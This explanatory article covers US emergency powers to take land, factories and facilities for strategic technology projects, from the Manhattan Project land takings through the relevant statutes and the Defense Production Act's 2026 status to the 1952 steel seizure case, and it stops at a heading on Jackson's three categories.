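# Emergency State Powers to Take Land and Facilities for Strategic Technology Projects

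## Kinds of taking and the rules common to them

Emergency powers over property are laws that let a government take control of private land, factories, equipment or companies faster, or on wider terms, than ordinary law allows. Governments have used them for atomic weapons, aircraft, radio, steel and computer chips. In a well-documented American example, the United States filed suit on October 6, 1942, for about 56,200 acres of eastern Tennessee, where the Army meant to build uranium plants. A federal judge signed an order the same day giving the government possession from October 7, according to a project history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that built the atomic bomb. Leslie Groves, the officer in charge, had signed the order to buy the land only on September 19, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant on the site.

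The government therefore had the right to enter 18 days after Groves's signature, before it had told the owners what it would pay. In an ordinary sale, possession, ownership and payment transfer at more or less the same time. Emergency law separates them, and much of the litigation over it concerns the time between them.

### Seven ways to get control

A government can get control of private property in seven main ways. They differ in who owns the property afterward, who runs it, who pays, and whether a judge has to act before the owner loses control.

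| Kind of control | Owner afterward | Who runs the property | Who pays | Does a court act first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase under threat of condemnation | Government | Government or its contractor | Government, at an agreed price | No |
| Condemnation | Government, for whatever interest it takes | Government or its contractor | Government, at a price a court can set | Yes |
| Requisition | Government, or the old owner if only the use changes hands | Government or whomever it names | Government, afterward | No |
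| Plant seizure | Old owner | Government, usually through the existing managers | Government, afterward, for the owner's loss | No |
| Priority order | Company | Company | Government, at the contract price | No |
| Regulation | Owner | Owner, within the rule | Normally nobody; the owner absorbs the loss | No |
| Forfeiture | Government | Government, which often sells it | Nobody | Usually |

Purchase under threat of condemnation looks like a normal sale, except that the owner knows the government can go to court if the talks fail. The War Department preferred this method during the Second World War. The Manhattan District reported that the department's negotiators offered the appraised value and had no authority to bargain.

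Condemnation, also called eminent domain, is the state's power to take private property for public use through a court, with payment. The suit names the land itself as a defendant, so the Tennessee case was titled *United States vs. 56,200 Acres of Land*. Congress routinely delegates the power to executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of the Federal Power of Eminent Domain to Nonfederal Entities* lists the Department of Homeland Security, which needed land for the Mexican border fence, among the heaviest recent users. The government often buys some tracts for a project and condemns others. At Hanford, the site in Washington State where the Army made plutonium, the War Department's *Hanford Engineer Works* memorandum counted about 2,000 tracts, of which the government had bought 683 directly and moved to condemn roughly 1,200.

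The government can take temporary use of property instead of full ownership (fee title). On June 21, 1943, it asked a federal court for such use of some property for war purposes, and the court gave it possession that day, according to District Judge Stone. The government can also condemn operating facilities. In June 1942 it condemned the properties of a working electric utility in Puerto Rico, as the First Circuit describes in *Puerto Rico Ry. Light & Power Co. v. United States* (1942). It filed a declaration of taking and deposited the estimated price, $6.25 million. Together, the declaration and deposit pass title before the final price is settled. The government could enter on July 20, three weeks after it filed.

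In a requisition, an official orders an owner to hand over property or its use without going through a court, and the two sides settle payment later. The Defense Production Act of 1950, the main American law for steering industry toward military needs, once included this power, but its requisition title lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to congressional testimony by Nicastro (2024), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. An official who wants to take a factory's machines outright today needs authority under another law.

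The Act still provides for priority orders, which require a company to accept a government contract and fill it ahead of its other customers. The company keeps its plant and managers and receives the contract price. Much of the burden falls on the customers who have to wait.

In a plant seizure, the government takes possession of a working factory, mine or other facility and operates it, usually for a limited time and without taking title. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies kept title, and their presidents continued to run the mills as managers for the government. Government lawyers argued that the owners did not need a court order to stop the seizure because they could sue for money afterward. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman within two months.

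Regulation leaves owners in control of their property but restricts what they may do with it, for example by forbidding exports or requiring a license. Owners usually receive no compensation, although American courts treat a sufficiently restrictive rule as a taking that requires it. Forfeiture is a penalty in which the government takes property because of its connection with a crime and pays nothing. FindLaw's *Eminent Domain Cases and History* places such property outside eminent domain law. A government cannot use forfeiture to acquire a site that has no connection with a crime, however urgent the project.

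### Which law, which trigger, what payment

Officials planning a taking, lawyers resisting it and judges hearing the case face the same three questions: which law allows the taking, whether the condition for using that law (its trigger) has been met, and what the government owes.

Disputes over the authority to take land arise even for ordinary projects such as post offices. In *United States v. Carmack* (1946, text on FindLaw), the federal government wanted about an acre and a half in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, for a post office and customhouse. The city held the land in trust for a park, a courthouse, a city hall and a library. Nobody doubted that the United States could condemn land in general, so the main issue was whether the statutes gave the Federal Works Administrator power to condemn land already in public use. The Supreme Court held that they did.

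Emergency statutes also change over time. Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, the main wartime condemnation law, on March 27, 1942, and by May 4 a federal court in Washington State was already ruling on a suit under it (Bowen, 1942, *United States v. 23.263 Acres of Land in Pierce Co*). Most powers under the Defense Production Act were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The stopgap funding bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in August contains an extension of the Act. The stopgap became law in early September and itself runs only to December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

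The conditions for using these powers range from demanding to almost nominal. A US president may issue priority orders whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", even without a declared emergency. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would allow the orders only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

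The Fifth Amendment ends with the words "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Under this clause, American courts require that the taking serve a public use and that the owner receive just compensation, which the Justice Department's *History of the Federal Use of Eminent Domain* equates with fair market value. The power to take property is older than the clause. In *Kohl v. United States* (1876), its first case on federal condemnation, the Supreme Court treated the power as essential to the government's existence. In 1896 it held that Congress could condemn part of the Gettysburg battlefield because the federal government may take land it needs to carry out one of its constitutional powers.

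Courts have given legislatures wide latitude over what counts as a public use. A government weapons plant easily qualifies, and the harder disputes involve land that will end up in private hands. The Fifth Amendment's payment requirement has no exception for war. Emergency statutes change when the owner is paid and can force the owner to leave before the amount is agreed, but they do not remove the government's obligation to pay.

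### War, emergency and peacetime

The legal states that matter for triggering these powers are declared war, imminent war, declared national emergency and ordinary peacetime. A country can be fighting without being in a declared war.

Only Congress can declare war for the United States. It has enacted 11 declarations, the last in 1942, and a similar number of statutes authorizing military force, by the count in the Federation of American Scientists' *Declarations of War* (2013). The two affect property differently. A declaration automatically activates a set of standby powers, while an authorization of force appears to activate none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*.

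Most standby laws do not expressly require a declaration of war. A state of war or a declared national emergency is enough. But courts have sometimes read "war" in a statute to mean formally declared war, and in two cases Congress has had to amend the law to correct them.

Who may start a war is also in dispute. In the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress took the position that a president may send troops into hostilities only after a declaration of war, after a specific authorization, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 3* describes presidents' claims to broader authority. The dispute matters to property owners because, if a statute requires only that a war exist, a president who starts the fighting may also create the condition for taking a factory.

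Some American statutes apply when war is imminent. No proclamation or vote establishes this, so an official has to judge whether war is imminent and may have to defend that judgment in court. A declared national emergency is easier to date because it begins with a presidential proclamation. The proclamation makes available only particular statutes that Congress wrote for emergencies, and the president has to name the ones in use.

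In peacetime, the government can still condemn land for any purpose Congress has authorized, through the usual court procedure. On July 3, 1941, five months before Pearl Harbor, the War Department sued for 12,918 acres in Louisiana on which to make explosives, in a case that District Judge Porterie handled. Priority orders and defense subsidies do not require a war either. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) notes that President Donald Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act in April 2026, covering electrical grid infrastructure and large-scale energy infrastructure, though by then the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. In October Trump invoked the Act again for oil production and refining, after finding them essential to national defense. According to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production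 Act for oil production, refining*, this allowed federal funding but took nobody's property.

### Why technology projects strain the rules

Strategic technology projects strain these rules more than a road or a post office does, most obviously because they move faster. Groves's predecessor, Colonel James Marshall, had put off buying the Tennessee site pending further study, while the scientists pressed for an immediate purchase. Groves moved to acquire it within two days of his appointment, according to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*. Setting a fair payment takes longer. Appraisers had to inspect each farm and compare recent sales, and they finished on December 31, 1942, twelve weeks after the government gained possession.

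Secrecy creates a different conflict, because a declaration of taking must state how the government will use the land, and the public-use requirement means little if nobody can find out what the use is. The Army had first labeled the Tennessee site a demolition range. Once the taking began, it told the public nothing, and rumors spread that a large private company wanted the land and that the War Department was abusing its power. The Manhattan District later conceded that a simple, harmless statement might have avoided part of the trouble, but said that security had ruled this out at the time.

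These projects also need a great deal of land at once. According to the Manhattan District's volume on Hanford, that site covered roughly 430,000 acres, mostly poor grazing land, and had about 1,500 residents. The Tennessee site, later called Oak Ridge, was much smaller but had about 800 separate tracts, many with defective titles. Paying the titleholder can leave out other people who depend on the land. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* recounts that Native Americans lost access to homelands and subsistence areas when the government took the three main atomic sites, and that some residents had only 30 days to leave.

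Divided ownership makes all of this harder. Even in rural Tennessee, the Army had to deal with mortgage lenders, scattered heirs, two counties that owned bridges, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency that owned land there. Industrial sites have more layers of ownership. In a computing facility, meaning a data center with its chips, power supply and network, one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the power plant. A government that took only the building could end up without the chips or the power supply.

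The main cases fall under all four legal states except imminent war, which officials have rarely had to rely on alone.

| Date | Case | Kind of control | Legal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | US Navy takes over private radio stations | Plant seizure | Declared war |
| June 1941 | US Army takes over the North American Aviation aircraft plant in California during a strike | Plant seizure | Declared emergency |
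| 1942 | Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for uranium | Condemnation | Declared war |
| 1942–43 | Los Alamos, New Mexico, for bomb design | Condemnation and purchase | Declared war |
| 1943 | Hanford, Washington, for plutonium | Purchase and condemnation | Declared war |
| 1952 | Truman takes over the steel mills; the Supreme Court rules against him | Plant seizure | Declared emergency, undeclared war in Korea |
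| 2025 | Dutch government takes power to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia | Control by order, without title | Peacetime |
| 2026 | Trump uses the Defense Production Act for grid and energy projects | Federal funding, with no taking | Undeclared hostilities with Iran |

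## Which United States laws allow a taking, and when

The United States has no single emergency takings law. Congress wrote the powers one at a time, mostly during or just before a war. Each statute covers a particular class of property and sets the conditions for taking it. Taking farmland for an explosives plant requires a different law from taking a working shipyard, and the shipyard law does not apply in peacetime. Lawyers cite these statutes by their place in the United States Code, the official compilation of federal law, so "10 U.S.C. 2663" means section 2663 of title 10, which covers the armed forces.

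### Land in war or imminent war

Section 2663 began as an act of July 2, 1917, three months after the United States entered the First World War. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Land acquisition authorities*, lets the secretary of a military department sue to condemn any interest in land, including its temporary use. When the country is at war or war is imminent, the government may take and use the land as soon as it files the petition, and the text does not require a judge's order first.

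The purposes still follow the 1917 wording. The secretary can condemn land for fortifications, coast defenses and training camps, for plants that produce nitrate, explosives or other munitions, and for supplying those plants with power. Nitrate is listed because explosives makers needed it and the country imported most of its supply from Chile. A uranium or plutonium plant can count as a munitions plant, but a laboratory that designs weapons without making any fits the wording less easily.

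In 2006 Congress added steps before the suit. The secretary must pursue every other practicable way of getting the land, negotiate with the owner, offer what the department considers fair market value, and report to the congressional defense committees. The suit can begin 21 days after the committees receive the report. This wait applies even in wartime, because the right to immediate use depends on filing the suit. The secretary can skip the wait by determining that the land is vital to national security and that delay would do harm, but must then report within seven days after the suit begins.

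In peacetime, section 2663 lets a secretary buy low-cost parcels for national defense, up to $4 million since December 2024, when Congress raised the limit from $750,000. A secretary can also buy land without waiting for the annual military construction act, but only if the purchase is urgent and needed to keep an existing installation working. The department can pay up to 12 percent of a property's appraised value for an option to buy it later. Larger purchases require express authority from Congress under a neighboring section.

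The 1917 list proved too short for the Second World War. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the War and Navy secretaries, and any other officer or agency the president authorized, condemn any real property they considered necessary for "military, naval, or other war purposes". They could take the property for temporary use, and could take machinery and other personal property on the site along with the land. They could take possession as soon as they filed the petition. Congress first set the act to expire at the end of 1944, then extended it. The land power had lapsed by the end of March 1947, leaving the military departments with the older, narrower list.

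### Factories in war or imminent war

The two main statutes for taking factories in wartime are 10 U.S.C. 4882 and 50 U.S.C. 82. Both descend from laws Congress passed shortly before it declared war on Germany in April 1917.

Section 4882, numbered 2538 until 2022, applies under the same conditions as the land power, when the country is at war or war is imminent. The president, acting through the head of any department, may order products from a company that makes or could make them, according to the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*. The company must comply and put the order ahead of all others. If it refuses to give the order priority, to make what the department ordered, or to sell at a price the department head considers reasonable, the president may take immediate possession of the plant. This power covers only plants that make arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies, or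 that the department head believes could readily be converted to make them.

The owner of a plant seized this way is entitled to "a fair and just rental". Anyone who fails to comply can go to prison for up to three years. The neighboring section lets the defense secretary prepare in peacetime by listing private arms plants and factories that could switch to ammunition, and recording their equipment and capacity.

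Section 82 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which began as a navy law of March 4, 1917, goes further in wartime. Its definitions are very broad. "Ship" includes aircraft, "war material" includes everything needed to produce arms and supplies, and "factory" includes any building used for manufacture, assembly, construction "or any process". The president can place compulsory orders, cancel or change existing contracts, and claim all or part of a factory's output, but only within the limits of the money Congress has appropriated.

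The president can also requisition any factory or part of one, even if the owner has no government contract and has not refused an order. The president sets the compensation, and an owner who rejects the amount receives half of it immediately and can sue for the rest, according to the full text on PocketLaw, a legal reference site.

The weakness of section 82 is that it applies "in time of war" and does not mention imminent war. The fighting with Iran in 2026 began without a declaration of war, so a government relying on section 82 would have had to persuade a court that an undeclared war counts. Section 4882 would have been safer, because such fighting supports at least a claim that war is imminent.

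### Plants and mines without a war

50 U.S.C. 3816 is the broadest power to take factories that requires neither war nor a declared emergency. Congress enacted it in 1948 as section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the law that revived the military draft. It has no expiration date.

Before the government can seize anything, Congress must have authorized the purchase of some article or material exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear weapons program after the war. The president must then determine that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and an agency must place an order with a company that operates "a plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing the article. The agency must tell the company that it is using this section, because that notice legally obliges the company to fill the order.

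The company must give the order whatever precedence the president sets and fill it on time. If the two sides cannot agree on a price, the company must still deliver and dispute the price later. The president may take immediate possession of the company's plant, and have any agency run it, only if the company "refuses or fails" to do these things. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* is broader on this point than section 4882, which mentions only refusal, so it could cover a company that fails to deliver because its workers are on strike.

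The government can take possession of any plant, mine or other facility belonging to that company to produce whatever articles or materials it needs. It pays rent, and state and federal laws on health, safety and employment still apply to the workers. Willful failure to comply is a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. No court has decided whether "other facility" includes a computing facility.

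In 1973 Congress also barred any order requiring payments above $25 million unless the president notifies the armed services committees and 60 days of continuous session then pass without either house voting to disapprove. Days in an adjournment of more than three days do not count, so a summer recess lengthens the wait. Congress has not raised the threshold, and few major weapons contracts now fall below it.

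Part of this rule is probably unenforceable, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. The Court did not object to laws that make the executive report a decision and wait before acting on it, so an owner could still challenge a seizure on the ground that the president skipped the notice or the 60-day wait.

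Section 3816 has a separate rule for steel. The president, through the defense secretary, can require every American steel producer to set aside the same percentage of its output for military orders, and can take possession of the plants of any producer that refuses. The government does not first have to place an individual order under the rest of the section. Truman relied on neither power when he took over the mills in 1952.

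### Who may use the factory powers

Sections 3816, 4882 and 82 all give their powers to the president. President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742 on January 8, 1991, shortly before the Gulf War, dividing the power to place orders among cabinet secretaries. The agriculture secretary can order food resources, the energy secretary all forms of energy, and the transportation secretary civil transportation. The commerce secretary can order everything else, including construction materials.

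Before an order can be placed under section 3816, the defense secretary must determine that prompt delivery for the armed forces is in the interest of national security, or the energy secretary must make an equivalent determination for the atomic energy programs. Under the two wartime statutes, the president must make the required determination first. When the defense secretary asks another department to place an order, that department has ten calendar days to place it or send the disagreement to the national security adviser.

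The order does not delegate the power to take property. A commerce secretary can tell a chipmaker to fill a military order first, but only the president can decide to seize its factory if it refuses. An owner's lawyer would first check whether the president had made that decision.

The order also has a smaller flaw that may help an owner. It cites 10 U.S.C. 4501 and 9501, which Congress repealed in 1993 when it put similar provisions into what is now section 4882. The government would answer that Congress moved the power rather than ending it, and most courts would probably agree.

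### Nuclear material, communications and military construction

Most property powers in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 do not require a war, but they cover only certain kinds of property. The government may buy, requisition or condemn plutonium, enriched uranium and the ores of uranium and thorium. It may also condemn land that contains those ores, and rights to enter land and prospect for them.

The Act contains a general power to acquire real property, which can be used for plant sites. A separate law, 40 U.S.C. 3113, lets any federal officer authorized to acquire real estate for a public use do so by condemnation. Together they let the government condemn a nuclear site through an ordinary lawsuit, but without the wartime right to enter the land as soon as it files.

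Under a stronger provision, if Congress declares a war or national emergency, the government may recover nuclear material from license holders, enter a licensed reactor or other nuclear facility, and operate it. The government must pay compensation for the damage. A presidential declaration alone does not trigger this power. Since Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, the Department of Energy has run the weapons and production work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has handled the licenses.

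The communications power in 47 U.S.C. 606, part of the Communications Act of 1934, is easier to trigger. It continues an older radio law that Woodrow Wilson used in 1917 when the Navy took over private stations. For radio, the president can proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, and may then close stations, remove their equipment or let a federal department use them. For telephone, cable and other wire systems, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war, and the power ends no later than six months after that state or threat does. An owner who rejects the president's compensation figure receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

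Under 10 U.S.C. 2808, after a declaration of war or a declared national emergency that requires the use of the armed forces, the defense secretary may carry out military construction projects that Congress never authorized, if they support that use. The secretary may spend only military construction funds that have not yet been committed. For national emergencies, Congress has capped the total cost at $500 million, or $100 million if all the construction is in the United States.

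The legal definition of military construction includes acquiring land, so an official can use section 2808 to start a project that needs a site. Section 2808 does not provide a quick way to take the site from an unwilling owner, and the government would still have to file an ordinary condemnation suit. The largest dispute over the section concerned the Mexican border wall, for which the Trump administration redirected $3.6 billion in 2019. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2020 that the wall was not necessary to support the use of the armed forces. The dispute ended without a Supreme Court decision on that point.

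### What a national emergency declaration adds

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets rules for declaring an emergency and for using the statutes that depend on one, but it grants no power over property. The president must name those statutes, and the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it earlier by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. The Act also ended the powers that presidents still held under earlier emergencies, including the one Truman declared in 1950.

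Of the statutes above, section 2808 becomes available when the president declares an emergency that requires the use of the armed forces, and the radio part of section 606 depends on a similar proclamation. An emergency declaration also lets the president use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Under that law the president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part in the hostilities or helped with them.

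A declared emergency does not activate the wartime right to enter land under section 2663 or the factory powers in sections 4882 and 82. An emergency proclamation alone therefore gives a president no new power to seize an American-owned factory.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. The original Act had seven titles. Title I covered priority orders, and Title III covered loans and other help to expand production. Title II contained the power to requisition property.

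Under Title II the president could requisition equipment, supplies, materials and the facilities needed to make them, or only their use. The president first had to find that national defense needed the property, that the need was immediate and could not wait or be met from another source, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. An owner who rejected the government's valuation received 75 percent of it at once and could sue for more. If the government no longer needed the property, the original owner could buy it back at fair value. In 1951 Congress added a power to condemn real property, similar to the power in the wartime land law, which lasted two years.

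Congress let Title II of the Defense Production Act expire in June 1953, and it also let the titles on prices, wages, labor disputes and credit lapse. It kept the parts that steer production without taking property. As a result, the Act gives little authority for a government takeover, though discussions of takeovers often mention it.

**Title I** lets the government issue priority orders and use allocations to direct how companies distribute scarce materials, services or facilities. The Act defines national defense to include energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an order need not involve weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes two further findings: that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires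 these findings only for controls on the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so an ordinary priority order for a single contract does not need them.

A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to compel compliance. But the Act does not let the government take possession of the plant. An official who wants to be able to do so as a last resort has to place the order under section 3816 or one of the wartime laws instead.

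**Title III** lets the government make or guarantee loans, make purchases or commit to them, pay subsidies, and install its own equipment in private factories. For purchases and subsidies under section 303, the president must personally determine that the item is essential to national defense. Spending above $50 million on one industrial shortfall requires an act of Congress, but the president can waive this requirement in a national emergency or to prevent a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Trump used that waiver in his April 2026 energy determinations.

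The government can also use Title III to become a part owner of a company. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, which would make the department its largest shareholder. The company's securities filings cite section 303 as the authority, although the section does not mention buying shares. Because the company agreed to the purchase, no court had to decide whether section 303 allows it.

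Presidents have delegated much of this authority to cabinet departments. A 2012 executive order set out the main division of authority among them. Trump changed it again in 2026 so that the Interior and Energy departments could use certain energy authorities independently, according to the local news report *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

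### The sunset date and the October 2026 order

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service counts two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. According to its report *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a November 2025 law ended the second lapse by extending the Act to January 30, 2026. A later extension moved the date to September 30, 2026.

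Section 2004 of the September stopgap then moved the Act's sunset date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The stopgap, H.R. 6500, began as a bill to renew duty-free treatment for African imports, but the Senate replaced its contents. The House took up the bill on September 1 and Trump signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

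Trump's October 22 determination on petroleum therefore rested on a law that had 50 days left to run. It used section 303 and again waived the statutory requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no further extension had been reported. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a legal alert from late October, predicted that Congress would choose among a large year-end package, another short extension into January or March 2027, and a mix of the two.

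If the date passes without action, officials lose the power to issue new Title I orders and make new Title III commitments, but existing contracts and commitments remain valid. Four sections of the Act do not expire: those on limits to wage and price controls, protection from liability for companies that comply with orders, voluntary agreements among companies, and government review of foreign investment. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 Trump authorized the defense secretary to use voluntary agreements to bring munitions makers together over supply problems. That effort could continue through a lapse because the section on voluntary agreements does not expire.

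The government has a partial substitute for Title I. Executive Order 12742, which Bush signed during the 1990–91 lapse, provides that the existing rules for priority orders also implement sections 3816, 4882 and 82, to the extent the law allows. Military orders could therefore continue under these older statutes without Title I. The statutes would not support priority orders for civilian power plants or disaster relief, and section 3816 would impose its 60-day wait on orders above $25 million.

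### What H.R. 7688 would change

In April, a House committee approved the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which has sponsors from both parties and would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The bill's largest limit is on Title I, where requiring a declared emergency or disaster would end the routine use of priority orders on the president's judgment alone. This might not restrict a determined president much, since the president also declares national emergencies.

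The bill would tighten some Title III controls and loosen others. It would remove the waiver that Trump and Joe Biden both used. But projects above the spending threshold would need only advance notice to Congress, not an act of Congress, and the threshold would rise from $50 million to $100 million. Officials other than the president would make the necessary determinations, and the Act's fund could carry over $2 billion from year to year, up from $750 million.

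The bill would set the first explicit limits on buying shares. The government could not use the Act to acquire equity if it would end up with 15 percent or more of a company. The fund's manager would have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and the government would have to seek to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible. Title III money could not go to companies in which the president, the vice president, members of the Act's oversight committee or their close relatives hold at least 20 percent of any class of equity.

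The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill includes no provision that would bring back requisition. If Congress passed the bill, only the Defense Production Act rows in the table below would change.

| Law | Trigger | What the government may take or do | Who decides | What blocks its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 2663(a)(2) | War or imminent war | Enter land on filing suit, for forts, camps, munitions plants and their power | Secretary of a military department | A purpose outside the list; a 21-day notice period, unless the secretary makes a national security exception |
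| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war | Order military products; take possession of a plant | President, through a department head | For possession, no refusal by the company |
| 50 U.S.C. 82 | War, perhaps only if declared | Order war material; requisition any factory | President | No state of war; for orders and output, no appropriated money |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | President's determination that prompt delivery serves national security | Take possession of a company's plants, mines or other facilities | President | No refused or failed order; goods not for the armed forces or atomic energy programs; notice and 60 days above $25 million |
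| Atomic Energy Act | None for material and land; war or emergency declared by Congress for operating private facilities | Nuclear material, ore land and plant sites; licensed nuclear facilities | Department of Energy or Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No nuclear purpose; for private facilities, no declaration by Congress |
| 47 U.S.C. 606 | Proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, also other emergencies | Close or use radio stations and wire systems | President | No proclamation; property outside communications |
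| 10 U.S.C. 2808 | Declared war, or a national emergency requiring the armed forces | Build without prior authorization; acquire sites by ordinary means | Defense secretary | No military need; spending caps; no uncommitted construction funds |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President's judgment that national defense requires it | Priority orders and allocations, with no taking of the plant | President or delegated department | Expiration on December 11, 2026 |
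| Defense Production Act, Title III | Finding that production is essential to national defense | Loans, purchases and subsidies, with no taking | President; departments for some loans | Expiration on December 11, 2026; the $50 million limit, unless waived |
| Second War Powers Act | Lapsed by March 1947 | Formerly, any real property for war purposes | Formerly, War and Navy secretaries and other authorized officers | No longer in force |
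| Defense Production Act, Title II | Lapsed June 30, 1953 | Formerly, equipment, materials, facilities and, from 1951, land | Formerly, the president | No longer in force |

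## Seizure without a statute and the 1952 steel case

If no statute lets the government take a factory, a president can only argue that the Constitution itself grants the power. Article II puts the president in charge of the executive branch and the armed forces, and government lawyers have claimed that these roles carry an "inherent" power to take property in a crisis. The Supreme Court's main ruling on that claim for factories is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which concerned President Truman's takeover of the steel mills. Youngstown was one of the steel companies, and Charles Sawyer was Truman's commerce secretary.

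### The wage dispute and the order

In November 1951, during the second year of the Korean War, the United Steelworkers union asked for better pay and conditions in the contract that would replace the one expiring on December 31. The talks failed, and the union announced a strike. On December 22 Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a wartime federal body that recommended settlements, and the union agreed to postpone the strike.

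The Board issued its recommendations on March 20, 1952. The union accepted them, but the companies did not. According to the government's *Brief for Petitioner*, the main obstacle may have been the companies' demand that any wage increase come with a price increase, which federal price officials thought would wreck their anti-inflation program. The union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

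A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, ordering Sawyer to take over the mills. The companies could still collect their revenue and pay dividends, but Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions, so the government could impose the raise that the owners had refused. The union called off the strike, and the mills, which had already begun to shut down, kept producing.

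Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. In a second message on April 21, he said Congress could reject it, but Congress neither approved nor ended the seizure.

### The laws Truman passed over

Congress had already given Truman several ways to respond. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition and condemnation powers in 1952, but the government's lawyers told the Court that the act's seizure provisions were "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Under the Selective Service Act, Truman could have seized mills that failed to fill military orders, but the government would have had to place those orders first, and it made no effort to do so.

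The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the main federal law on strikes, let the president ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. Truman told Congress that he did not want to force the steelworkers to keep working without a contract, which they had already done voluntarily for about 100 days. His lawyers argued that this voluntary delay had achieved more than the Act could. Justice Tom Clark answered that even if this was true, the Act gave the president no power to seize a plant. Congress had voted down a proposal to add that power in 1947.

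The government's complaint about time was weaker than it looked, because more than three months passed between the union's first strike notice and the seizure. Truman could have used that time to place the military orders or ask Congress for a new law.

### The ruling and the return of the mills

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 David Pine, a federal district judge, ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended Pine's order the same day, so the government kept the mills during the appeal. On May 3 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. It heard arguments on May 12 and 13 and ruled on June 2, 55 days after the seizure.

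The justices rejected the government's argument that a later suit for money would be enough, because earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything when officials took their property unlawfully, and because the damage from government control of a working business would be hard to measure. An owner facing a seizure with no legal basis therefore has a strong reason to seek a court order at once.

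The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote its opinion, and Justices Felix Frankfurter, William O. Douglas, Robert Jackson and Harold Burton joined it. Clark agreed only with the result. Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton.

The government returned the mills to the companies that day, and the steelworkers walked out. The strike ended in late July with a wage increase for the workers and permission for the companies to raise their prices.

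### Black's reasoning

Black reasoned that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and the government did not claim that one did. Black also found no authority for it in any of the constitutional provisions the government cited.

Black wrote that the president's command of the armed forces did not authorize the seizure, because the cases supporting broad military power concerned commanders fighting in a theater of war. Keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers. The duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not authorize it either, because Truman's order did not carry out a law. Like a statute, it announced a policy, gave reasons for it and authorized an official to make further rules. Black added that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without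 authority, that did not take away Congress's power to make the laws.

Douglas also argued that even a week's seizure is a taking that requires compensation, and that only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. He concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure, though he allowed that it could approve one afterward.

On this reasoning a president could never seize a factory without Congress's approval, however serious the crisis. But seven of the nine justices, including the three dissenters, left some room for a seizure without a statute. Louis Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, notes that only Black and Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority. Clark thought that the Constitution gives the president extensive power in a grave national emergency, but that a president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down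 for that kind of crisis. Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or a threatened attack, since the case involved neither.

### Jackson's three categories

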